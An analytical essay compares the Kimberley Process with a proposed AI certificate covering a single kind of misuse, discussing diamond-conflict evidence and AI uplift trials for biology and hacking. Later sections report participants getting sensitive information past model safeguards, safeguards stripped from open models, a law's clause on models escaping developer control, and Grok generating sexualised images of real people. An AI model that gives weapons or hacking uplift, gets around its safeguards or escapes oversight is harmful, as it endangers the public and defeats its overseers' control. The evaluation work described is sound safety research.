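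Producers fear that other governments would use a wider definition against them. According to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025), they argued at that year's meeting in Dubai that covering state forces would go beyond the scheme's scope, politicise its work and divide its members. Two years earlier, they had accused an "aggressive minority" of trying to force the war in Ukraine onto the agenda, as Rapaport's *African Producers' Group Criticizes Efforts to Discuss Russia at KP* reports. India chaired the scheme in 2026, and at the UN that November its ambassador accepted a role for due diligence but warned against standards that become "disguised barriers to trade" for developing countries, according to IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds, India at UN projects way to* (2026).

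The worry is reasonable, because a finding that a state's army abused miners is a judgement on its government, and under the present rules that government's rivals and trade competitors would make it. But a rule that protects governments from malicious accusations also protects them from true ones, and some of the governments asking for this protection have had a lot to hide.

### A question a border official can answer

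A customs officer in Antwerp can check a parcel's papers, seal and weight, and whether its country of origin is under embargo. The officer cannot tell from the parcel how old the digger was. Someone has to visit the pit to find that out, and has to keep going back because the answer changes.

Bin Sulayem describes the scheme as a "floor of assurance" that national laws enforce, and he thinks no voluntary promise by companies can match it. Even people who want a wider definition want it to be usable. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* reports that Ronnie VanderLinden, the World Diamond Council's president, told the New Delhi meeting that governments needed wording they could apply and the trade could put into practice.

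IPIS's complaint that a yes-or-no verdict leaves little room for gradual improvement is fair, but it is also a reason not to widen the scheme, because the main penalty is an all-or-nothing export ban. IPIS's interviews in *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic* suggest that the embargo there often hurt small-scale miners more than armed groups. Mitchell (2012), in *A more formal engagement*, cites research showing that a temporary suspension of Ghana's diamond trade seriously disrupted local people's lives and reduced their income. The scheme had suggested the suspension because smugglers were allegedly passing Ivorian stones off as Ghanaian.

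If the scheme punished child labour in the same way, parents who sent their children to dig because they were poor would become poorer, and so would neighbours who had kept their children in school. A buyer carrying out due diligence can instead keep buying, press for changes and come back to see whether they happened. This seems a better argument for narrow scope than the ones Bin Sulayem gives, because it is about what happens to the miners. It is weaker for violence by guards at a large company mine, where the scheme could block one company's stones without affecting anyone else's. From 2009 to 2011 it did hold back exports from a single field, Marange.

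### Leaving labour and rights to other bodies

As Zimbabwe's mines minister, Walter Chidhakwa opposed adding human rights to the definition of conflict diamonds. "We deal diamonds," he said, according to Gems2Jewellery's *Zimbabwe Opposes New 'Conflict Diamonds' Definition*, and he added that the UN had another organ besides the Kimberley Process. In SAnews' *Kimberley Process meeting reflects on progress*, South Africa's minerals minister, Susan Shabangu, said the scheme "cannot be seen to be duplicating" the work of other organisations, and gave the industry's System of Warranties for polished stones as an example.

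Support for a narrow scheme extended beyond producers. Gillian Milovanovic, the American who chaired the scheme in 2012, worked for a new definition of conflict diamonds but wanted it to remain about conflict. In remarks quoted in SALO's *Ambassador Welile Nhlapo To Take Over Chair of the Diamond Kimberley Process*, she excluded general human rights issues and the transparency of diamond revenues. In Rapaport's *Can The KP Be Saved?*, she said that other bodies were already working on revenue and that the scheme's capacities were limited.

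Bin Sulayem treats the certificate as the legal minimum and due diligence as a second layer, in which companies address labour and human rights by following guidance such as the OECD's. He says the industry "voluntarily adheres to both". That is hard to accept given Human Rights Watch's survey of jewellers, none of which could trace all its diamonds to a mine. The other bodies that defenders name do exist. A UN human rights body can condemn a government, and a diamond exchange can expel a dealer, but none of these bodies can stop a shipment at a border, as the scheme can when papers are missing. The division of labour is sensible on paper, but its enforceable part covers only one harm.

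### The industry now wants a wider scheme

The World Diamond Council defends the scheme's record but not the present definition. In the same reply about Zimbabwe, Asscher said the scheme should also cover systemic violence unrelated to civil war. He wrote that a certificate could reliably show only that a stone had no link to civil conflict, so companies also had to do their own due diligence.

By November 2025 the council was asking for a broader definition. *WDC president calls for decision to be made on modernised definition* (Parker, 2025) reports a proposal that included forced labour, child labour and violence by state or private security forces. The Dubai meeting rejected any change a few days later, and the council's president, Feriel Zerouki, blamed a few participants who wanted the scheme to reach into "sovereign decisions and State actions". She said in a statement that the scheme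 could not do this because it was "not a political or a security body" (quoted in Parker, 2025, *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*). It is hard to see how the scheme could have policed violence by state forces without reaching into state actions.

The African producers have also changed their position, and backed wording that would cover armed groups other than rebels, provided it did not affect members' sovereignty, according to Rapaport's *African Group Names Countries That Blocked New Conflict-Diamond Definition* (2025). So the definition agreed in 2002 has fewer defenders than it used to. Most people who still want to limit the definition want it to exclude the conduct of states.

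### Did fighting fall where the diamonds are?

If governments achieved anything with their narrow promise, it should have been less war. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, provide the best evidence that they did. They divided Africa into square cells of half a degree, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and kept 10,128 of them. For every year from 1997 to 2013, they recorded whether at least one battle took place in each cell.

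The researchers used a map of where river diamonds are likely to be, rather than comparing places with and without diamond mines, because fighting changes where people dig and records of small mines are poor. The map starts from old rock formations that can hold diamonds and follows the rivers downstream for up to 600 kilometres, because water carries the stones away from the rock. This gave 689 diamond cells. People can work river deposits with simple tools, and most conflict diamonds came from them.

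The method, difference-in-differences, accounts for each cell's usual level of fighting and each year's level across the continent, then tests whether the gap between diamond cells and other cells changed after the scheme began. The last three columns of the table give the size of that gap compared with 2001, in percentage points.

| Period | Diamond cells with a battle | Other cells with a battle | Main estimate | Without Angola and Sierra Leone | With stricter controls |
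|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 8.6% | 3.6% | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 2002–2005 | 3.8% | 3.1% | −5.5 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| 2006–2009 | 2.9% | 3.3% | −6.5 | −4.0 | −3.7 |
| 2010–2013 | 4.1% | 5.1% | −7.2 | −4.5 | −2.9 |

In an average year before the scheme, 8.6% of diamond cells had a battle. The gap between diamond cells and comparison cells was 5.5 percentage points lower in 2002–2005 than in 2001. Binzel and colleagues conclude that the scheme more than halved armed conflict in diamond cells.

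Using 2001 as the base year makes the effect look somewhat larger, because the gap was 1.1 points wider that year than in 1997–2000, a difference small enough to be chance. Measured from 1997–2000, the gap fell by 4.4 points, or about half. The apparent growth of the effect after 2009 also needs careful interpretation, because fighting in diamond cells was rising again by then, though more slowly than elsewhere.

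The stricter controls account for weather and terrain, and they compare each diamond cell only with other cells in the same country and year. With these controls, the estimate for 2002–2005 falls from 5.5 to 4.5 points. A peace deal that calmed a whole country equally would not affect this estimate, but one that mainly calmed the diamond districts, where rebels had most reason to fight, still would.

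The result also holds in a second database of conflicts, where the fall is 5.1 points, and when the economists leave out cells with deposits suited to industrial mining. They first issued the paper in September 2023, and the January 2024 version appears to be the latest.

### Gold, and the two wars that ended in 2002

Something other than the scheme might have calmed Africa's small-scale mining districts in these years. To check, the economists ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. They used the 4,405 cells suited to river gold, which people dig in much the same way as river diamonds but which needs no Kimberley certificate. If better policing or higher farm incomes had calmed these districts, fighting should have fallen in the gold cells too. Fighting in the gold cells did not change relative to other cells, either before or after 2002.

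The placebo test makes a general explanation unlikely. It cannot rule out causes peculiar to diamond areas, and there is an obvious candidate. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, the year that Binzel and colleagues treat as the scheme's first. (Certification formally began in January 2003, but participants had agreed in March 2002 that countries able to issue certificates should do so at once.)

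Leaving out Angola and Sierra Leone lowers the estimate for 2002–2005 to 2.8 points, so about half the early effect came from those two countries. The later estimates, 4.0 and 4.5 points, are firmer. But in this smaller sample, the gap was already 1.8 points wider in 2001 than in 1997–2000. Measured from those earlier years instead of 2001, the early fall is about one point, and the later ones are between two and three. The smaller sample also still includes Liberia, whose war ended in 2003, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the big regional war formally ended the same year.

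The scheme probably reduced fighting somewhat, but the headline figure probably overstates its effect by including some peace that armies and negotiators brought about.

### A count of battles leaves out the miners

Binzel and colleagues use a database that sorts violence into battles, explosions and other remote attacks, and violence against civilians. They chose battles, which the database defines as fights between two organised armed groups, because the scheme's purpose is to cut off rebels. They report no separate test for violence against civilians.

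A soldier shooting an unarmed digger or a guard setting a dog on one does not count as a battle, so the main result would be the same whether such attacks had doubled or stopped. The economists also try the total number of deaths as a measure, and it falls too. But that total mixes fighters with civilians and mostly reflects whether anyone died in a cell. Their second database includes attacks on civilians but pools them with everything else.

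The study supports the claim that the scheme did some good at its own task, but it does not answer Human Rights Watch's complaint. A defender could argue that less war probably means fewer abuses of every kind. That is plausible for Sierra Leone, where rebels had been the main danger to people near the mines, but the argument does not apply to mines where the danger comes from the state.

### Earlier researchers were less sure

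Before this study, there was little evidence of the scheme's effect on conflict. Binzel and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In 2016, Heffernan compared whole countries that have river diamonds with artificial comparison countries built from data on other countries, and found less conflict after the scheme. In 2017, Berman and colleagues found no substantial effect, but they studied industrial mines, which rebels seldom controlled.

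Mitchell, a consultant who had audited two countries for the scheme, called its ability to stop rebels from profiting "largely untested". The wars it was designed for had ended before it started. The one conflict embargo it had imposed by then, on Côte d'Ivoire, had no apparent effect on the trade in Ivorian stones. He thought the scheme's real achievement was helping poor governments tax diamonds they had previously failed to track, because every legal export had to pass through one office. He considered that income important for countries recovering from war.

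*International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (Borsky and Leiter, 2022) finds that the scheme reduced trade in rough diamonds from countries with continuing internal conflicts. Mitchell also reports a former De Beers manager's recollection that some rough diamonds became cheaper in Antwerp once rebel goods were harder to sell. If a scheme only forced rebels to sell at a steep discount, they would still have less money for weapons, and two World Bank economists suggested in 2003 that this might be success enough.

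### In Congo, the fighting moved

Certificates can reduce violence at the certified site without reducing it overall. The evidence comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where more than a hundred armed groups operate and many take money from small mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law, made listed companies disclose how they avoid financing these groups when they buy tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. Buyers responded with a boycott. A regional organization of governments then introduced conflict-free certificates for individual mines, so that their minerals could be sold abroad legally.

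Chang and Christensen (2024), in *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, studied the certified gold mines. They chose gold because older certification systems for the other three minerals would have confounded the comparison. In the three years after inspectors first visited a mine, the chance of conflict within 10 kilometres of it fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31%, relative to uncertified mines in the same territory. The chance rose by 1.9 points between 25 and 50 kilometres away, and by 5.1 points between 50 and 75 kilometres away. It hardly changed across the area as a whole.

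Their explanation is that looting leaves traces inspectors can see, while an armed group that quietly taxes the miners and keeps order is hard to detect. Certified ore sells for more than smuggled ore, and inspectors return to a selected mine every year, so a group that taxes the mine gains by keeping it peaceful. Because the group has a limited number of fighters, moving them to protect the certified mine leaves uncertified mines exposed.

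Chang and Christensen also cite a survey that found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones. Given the conflict data, this difference looks more like a result of the groups changing where they operate than the success it would suggest on its own.

In several earlier studies, researchers found more conflict around Congolese gold after the 2010 law and suspected that armed groups had left tin, tantalum and tungsten, which are easier to trace, for gold. With newer data, Chang and Christensen find no significant change in conflict around gold mines when the law passed. Other researchers have reported less conflict in the regions the law covered, so the matter is unsettled.

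The diamond result could also reflect displacement. The Kimberley Process certifies exports from whole countries, so rebels cannot gain by cleaning up a single mine. They could still move to another mineral or another district, and the diamond study might not detect it. A fall of 5.5 percentage points across 689 cells means about 38 fewer cells with a battle each year. If all of those battles had moved to the other 9,439 cells, the share of those cells with fighting would have risen by only 0.4 points, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other events in Africa. If they had all moved to gold areas, the rise there would have been about one point, and the gold estimates are not precise enough to exclude it. The study shows that diamond areas became more peaceful compared with the rest of Africa, but it is weaker evidence that Africa as a whole became more peaceful.

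### Where "less than 1%" comes from

Defenders most often cite conflict diamonds' share of the world market. Bin Sulayem writes that it was 4–15% before the scheme and is now "consistently below 1 per cent", but he gives no source for either figure.

The figure dates back at least to the scheme's tenth anniversary, when Shabangu said that more than 99% of diamonds were conflict-free. Mining Weekly's *More than 99% of diamond trade is conflict-free* reported her claim alongside a Kimberley Process estimate of nearly 15% for the 1990s, but that estimate was for "unaccounted diamonds", which could include ordinary smuggling. Her own government used a much lower starting figure when the scheme was new. *South Africa's Role in the Kimberley Process*, from its foreign ministry, DIRCO, puts conflict diamonds at less than 4% of world production. Depending on the starting figure, the share fell by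 more than nine-tenths or by about three-quarters. None of these accounts includes a calculation, and there does not appear to be a published one.

A related statistic has changed meaning over time. Mining Weekly, citing the scheme's website, reported that the scheme's members accounted for about 99.8% of world production, which measures membership. Ten years later, the article for Good Governance Africa described the members as "stemming 99.8%" of the production that meets the definition of conflict diamonds, which would be a success rate.

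Even so, the share may well be under 1%, because the figure counts only rebel finance, as IDEX Online points out. The Central African Republic, which came under embargo in 2013, mined 0.23% of the members' carats from 2004 to 2013, according to production figures that Binzel and colleagues collected. If smugglers had sold every one of its stones abroad, the embargo would have failed completely, but conflict diamonds from there would still have been far below 1% of the trade.

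The share of conflict diamonds would be very different under a different definition. Zimbabwe mined 2.9% of the carats in the same period, so counting its diamonds on the grounds of violence by state forces could have pushed the share above 1%. Russia mined 25%, so the share would be about a quarter if the definition included diamonds that help a state pay for a war and all of Russia's stones counted.

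## The case for an AI certificate limited to one kind of misuse

Supporters of a narrow AI misuse certificate can use the main argument for the Kimberley Process, which is that rivals will accept a small promise more readily than a large one. They can also argue that a biological attack could kill more people than the diamond wars did, and that testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker.

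### Starting with the worst harm

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (2024) defends frontier safety frameworks that cover only catastrophic risks, meaning "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". The Federation admits that this is an important limitation, but argues that catastrophes matter most when a company is deciding whether to build a more capable model, and that companies can handle other harms under separate policies. It also wants governments to regulate catastrophic risk, because nobody can enforce a company's commitments to itself.

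A rare harm can still do the most damage on average. If AI models added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an outbreak that kills a million people, they would cause an average of a thousand deaths a year, even though nearly every year would pass without an attack. Nobody knows the real probability, so this calculation can't prove that biological misuse deserves priority, but it does show why the absence of attacks so far is poor reassurance.

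Some of these harms are also irreversible. No one can recall an infectious agent after it is released, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after they are published. Regulators often wait for accidents and then tighten the rules, which works badly if the first accident could be a pandemic. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because companies often recover from break-ins. A certifier who relied on irreversibility would therefore have to concentrate on attacks that could kill people, such as those on power or water supplies.

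### Agreement, up to a point

Two American states have written laws about AI catastrophes. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, covers the risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists three ways this could happen: the model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

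Both laws cover harms based on their size and allow for several causes, so they support a focus on catastrophe more than a certificate for one kind of misuse. California's clause on cyberattacks also covers only a model that attacks without supervision. A certificate for cyber misuse would address a hacker who uses a model as an assistant, which the clause does not cover.

Developers agree more closely on which misuses to watch. In METR's comparison of twelve company policies, eleven list biological or chemical weapons, eleven list hacking or malware, and only two mention unlawful discrimination. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that six competing developers use slight variations on one biological threshold. The threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce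 or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

The developers agree on the question of whether a model gives significant help, but the Forum admits that nobody has settled what "significant" means, so each company still decides how much help is too much. A certifier would have to set a threshold, and the developers might then no longer agree.

### How a certifier would measure uplift

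*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk standards were written for systems with a narrow purpose, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus on how to manage the risks of general-purpose ones. Risk managers usually begin by specifying a system's purpose. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, but a certifier who names one misuse at least has a definite place to start.

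The next steps resemble a drug trial. The certifier chooses a threat and a type of attacker, recruits people like that attacker, gives the model to some of them and compares their results with those of the rest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure close to the one a certifier would need. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which was testing a model before its release.

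They defined their attacker as a non-expert. For most of the weapons, this meant someone who had taken at least one university-level course in the relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. They had 527 such people plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. One group used a search engine and another used the model. A third wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model in a second session, so the researchers could separate help with starting a plan from help with improving one. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which writers had used the model.

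Before collecting any data, the researchers decided to count uplift as material only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, the researchers found no material uplift, although specialists rated the model's teaching as expert-level or better in 19% of cases.

Amazon then trained the model against the kinds of request that had produced the uplift and updated its content filter. When it ran the test again, the model no longer crossed the line. A certifier would do much the same, but would be judging somebody else's product. It would also let skilled testers try to get round the filters, and repeat the work after any update that changed the model's abilities or safeguards. However often it retested, specialists would still have to estimate whether the plans would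 work, because nobody can carry them out.

### What a six-point uplift means

Suppose 50 people attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for the dangerous one, using only the internet, and 15 succeed. Another 50 attempt the same task with both the internet and the model, and 18 succeed. The success rates are 30% and 36%, so the measured uplift is 6 percentage points.

A gap that small could easily be chance. To find the usual 95% margin of error, multiply each group's success rate by its failure rate and divide by the number of people in the group. Then add the two results, take the square root and multiply by 1.96:

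1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.18

The margin is about 18 points either way. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 24.

The developer could honestly report that it had found no statistically significant uplift. But a certifier who had promised an uplift of no more than 10 points could not sign the certificate, because an uplift of 24 points is still possible. If the two success rates stayed the same, the certifier would need about 1,060 people in each group to bring the top of the range down to 10 points.

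Amazon's rule also has this problem. A model fails only if there is convincing evidence that it helps, so a small or noisy trial makes a pass more likely. A certificate should require convincing evidence that the help is below a limit, so that a poor trial counts against the developer who paid for it.

### Biology in the laboratory and at the desk

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

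Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 40% and 19%, so it was too small to reliably detect a difference at the success rates they got. When they pooled the results from all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps, even if they did not finish.

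Whether these models would earn a certificate depends on whether its limit is set in percentage points or as a ratio. The trial roughly rules out an uplift of more than seven percentage points on the core tasks, so the models would pass a ten-point limit. But they might have made success up to 2.6 times as likely, so they would fail a limit that forbids doubling an attacker's chances. The ratio is the better measure when success is rare, because a rise from 1% to 3% is only two points but triples the number of successful attackers.

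Models from the same period helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information, which is a reason to test the safeguards as well as the model.

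So a certifier who used only computer tests might fail a model that a laboratory trial would pass. A laboratory trial is closer to the real harm, but it is slow. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of Hong's trial, and the researchers published their results six months after it ended. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models do better. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about a model released today.

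A certifier could save money by using computer tests first and running laboratory trials only for models that score well. But leading models already match or beat experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology and software tasks that major developers use, so most of them would still need laboratory trials.

### A clearer result in hacking

Researchers can build a practice network that works much like a real one, so a hacking trial involves less guesswork. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network.

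Thirteen of the 20 people with the model obtained findings on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The uplift is 50 points, with a margin of about 26 by the formula above, so this small trial is enough to show a large effect. When the researchers ran the model alone, it found 22 weaknesses but never got into the internal network, so it was not doing all the work for the people who used it.

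That model could not qualify for any sensible certificate against cyber misuse. But penetration testers do this work to protect companies, and a developer that made its model less useful to attackers would probably make it less useful to testers too. The conflict is sharper than in biology, where far fewer people have a legitimate need for help with dangerous agents.

### What Moonshot took out

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to limit this kind of misuse in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The company had noticed that its models got better at hacking with more training, although nobody had set out to teach them to hack. It removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

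*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in real software and asking it to exploit them. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version failed twice as often but still solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made over Kimi K3.

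Outsiders cannot check this in-house test, but it supports one part of the case for narrow certificates. Because Moonshot had picked a single misuse, it could measure the model with and without the cuts and publish both numbers. The test also shows that removing one skill from a general model is hard, since much of what a hacker needs is ordinary knowledge of code.

Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it did not want open models to extend the limits of hacking ability, and that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On its own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. So a certifier who set an absolute limit would probably reject K3.1 Pro, while one who asked only whether it added to what hackers already had might approve it.

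### Do the other harms have their own laws?

Defenders of the diamond scheme also left other harms to other bodies, none of which could stop a shipment. Supporters of a narrow AI certificate can argue that they are in a better position because enforceable laws already cover many of the harms it would leave out. Fraud is a crime whether or not someone uses a model to commit it. Discrimination law applies to employers who let software choose their staff, and most countries have child-protection laws and police to enforce them.

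But making biological weapons and breaking into computers are crimes too. If being illegal were reason enough to leave a harm out, the certificate would cover nothing.

The argument is stronger when it is about timing. A court can order an employer to compensate a rejected applicant, and a regulator who receives many complaints can change the rules, but no court can undo a pandemic. The threat of prison also does little to stop an attacker who expects to die. Governments therefore have a reason to act earlier, on the tool itself, when the law cannot repair the harm. This supports a certificate for biological misuse much more than one for ordinary hacking, which the police investigate after the event, as they do fraud.

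The existence of a law also doesn't show that it works on AI. These laws often bind the person who uses a model more clearly than the company that made it, and a fraudster in another country may be out of reach. But AI differs from diamonds in who enforces the law. At Marange, the government responsible for protecting the miners employed the soldiers who were abusing them, whereas a regulator that investigates an AI company for discrimination is usually not investigating its own government.

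### A threshold built for one attacker

A certificate limited to one harm must still specify which attackers it covers. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies fully agree only on measuring how much a model helps low-skilled attackers, although some also have thresholds for help to trained scientists. Amazon's trial left out people with medium or high skill.

Other attackers may matter as much. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five worrying cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used its Claude model for biology. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. An analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts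 Argue* (2026) concludes that governments can block some lone attackers by cutting off information and materials, but mostly have to rely on deterrence against other states' weapons programmes.

Novices still can't be ignored. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

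A certifier could answer the objection by naming several types of attacker and testing how much the model helps each. But every combination of attacker and threat would need its own trial, and the certifier could not recruit a state weapons programme for one. The Kimberley Process has a similar gap, since it covers only diamonds that fund rebel wars. A certifier that tested an AI model only with novices should say so on the certificate, because the model could pass and still greatly help a trained biologist.

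### Anyone can download another model

The Kimberley Process can shut outsiders out of its market, but nobody can keep uncertified AI models out of circulation. If a certified model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can download an open-weight model instead.

The alternatives are already useful to attackers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking despite its safeguards. Some people also strip the safeguards out of open models, and CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that versions altered this way have almost no guardrails. The clearest uplift in any of these trials came from DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which attackers could use without anyone's certificate. Yu and colleagues chose it for the penetration testing trial partly because it seldom interrupted the work for safety reasons.

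Supporters can reply that the open models are behind. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the report on those government tests, places Kimi K3 well below the newest leading models. Holding back the most capable models would give software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare. But the delay may be short, since Moonshot's open models went from 33.3% to 81% on the company's own test in about three months.

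Open models also affect the certificate itself, because testers measure uplift partly against them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3 by giving novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody did laboratory work, but the choice of comparison matters more here than the result. If Kimi K3 already gives a novice a great deal of help, Beam could give just as much and show no uplift. Successive developers could each pass such a test with a model slightly better than the last, while the help available to an attacker kept growing.

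The Frontier Model Forum suggests that comparing models with the resources of a fixed year can prevent this, but warns that a fixed year may become too inflexible. A certifier could report both a comparison with the fixed year, to show how much help the model gives in total, and a comparison with current tools, to show how much its release adds.

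## The case that a one-misuse AI certificate leaves out too much

A model that passed every trial described so far could still screen out older job applicants, break into a website nobody had asked it to attack, or help someone run a romance scam, and a certificate limited to biological or cyber misuse would cover none of these.

The certificate omits other kinds of misuse, unintended harm to users and the public, and harmful conduct by the system itself. How much each omission matters depends on how well something else deals with that harm.

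### Fraud

Fraud fits the definition of misuse exactly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users was offering Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a writing aid for romance scams. That figure counts the bot's users and is a poor guide to how many victims they found.

A certifier could test for fraud with the same kind of trial as for hacking, by comparing scam letters that people write with and without the model. Fraud is already doing damage, though one scam does far less than an outbreak that may never happen.

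### What xAI signed, and what Grok did

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI complained that other parts of the code would hold back innovation. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 organisations that signed the whole code and, separately, xAI as the only one that signed just part of it.

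At the end of December 2025, people on Musk's social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and girls into sexualised pictures, which Grok posted publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group did not look at the requests behind the images, so its total includes pictures of invented people and cannot show how many real people Grok depicted without their consent.

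The two chapters xAI refused to sign deal with copyright and with documents about the model, so they would not have required it to block the images. The chapter it did sign mentions such images by name. The case therefore seems a poor test of narrow commitments, even though xAI made a limited safety promise and its product then did great harm.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control of the model; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also list other risks that might be systemic, and the examples it has to consider include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. If the developer's analysis finds that one of these other risks is systemic, the developer must decide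 what level of risk is acceptable and withhold the model if the risk exceeds that level.

But a risk can drop out during that analysis. To count as systemic, it has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and smaller models can also make sexualised pictures of real people, so a developer could argue that this risk is not systemic and analyse it no further. It could not do that with biological weapons, which are on the compulsory list. The chapter therefore requires developers to address a small set of risks and largely lets them decide which of the many others to include.

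xAI may have left the images off its list, assessed the risk and got it wrong, or decided that its image generator was not the kind of model the chapter covers. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because a developer sends its analysis to the EU's AI Office, which has to respect commercial confidentiality. Nobody could have fined xAI under the AI Act at the time, because the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

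Critics of narrow certificates can still cite the episode to show that a company can hold a genuine safety commitment focused on catastrophes while its product harms people on a very large scale in another way. It does not show that the narrow commitment made xAI more careless, since nobody knows what the company would have done without it. Nor does it show that a wider one would have helped. *Wired* had reported in December 2025 that people could get Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to edit photos of real women to show them in bikinis, and both companies had signed all three chapters. Their tools did not cause a public flood of images on the same scale, but that seems more likely to be because Grok was built into a social network that displayed the results than because Google and OpenAI had signed two more chapters.

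The Grok case is at least as much about weak enforcement as about narrow scope. The diamond scheme had a similar problem at Marange in 2009, when its members had grounds to suspend Zimbabwe under the existing rules but chose not to.

### Harm that nobody intended

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and had discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility.

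That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful, so the figure measures how many people a bad answer could reach, not how many the model harmed. Still, a small fault in how a model responds could matter to many people, and a test of its virology knowledge would not find that fault.

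Discrimination is harder to see, because applicants rarely learn why a program turned them down. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley bring an age discrimination case against Workday, which makes hiring software, on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period at issue. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday's tools are more specialised than a chatbot, but employers can use a general model to screen applicants too.

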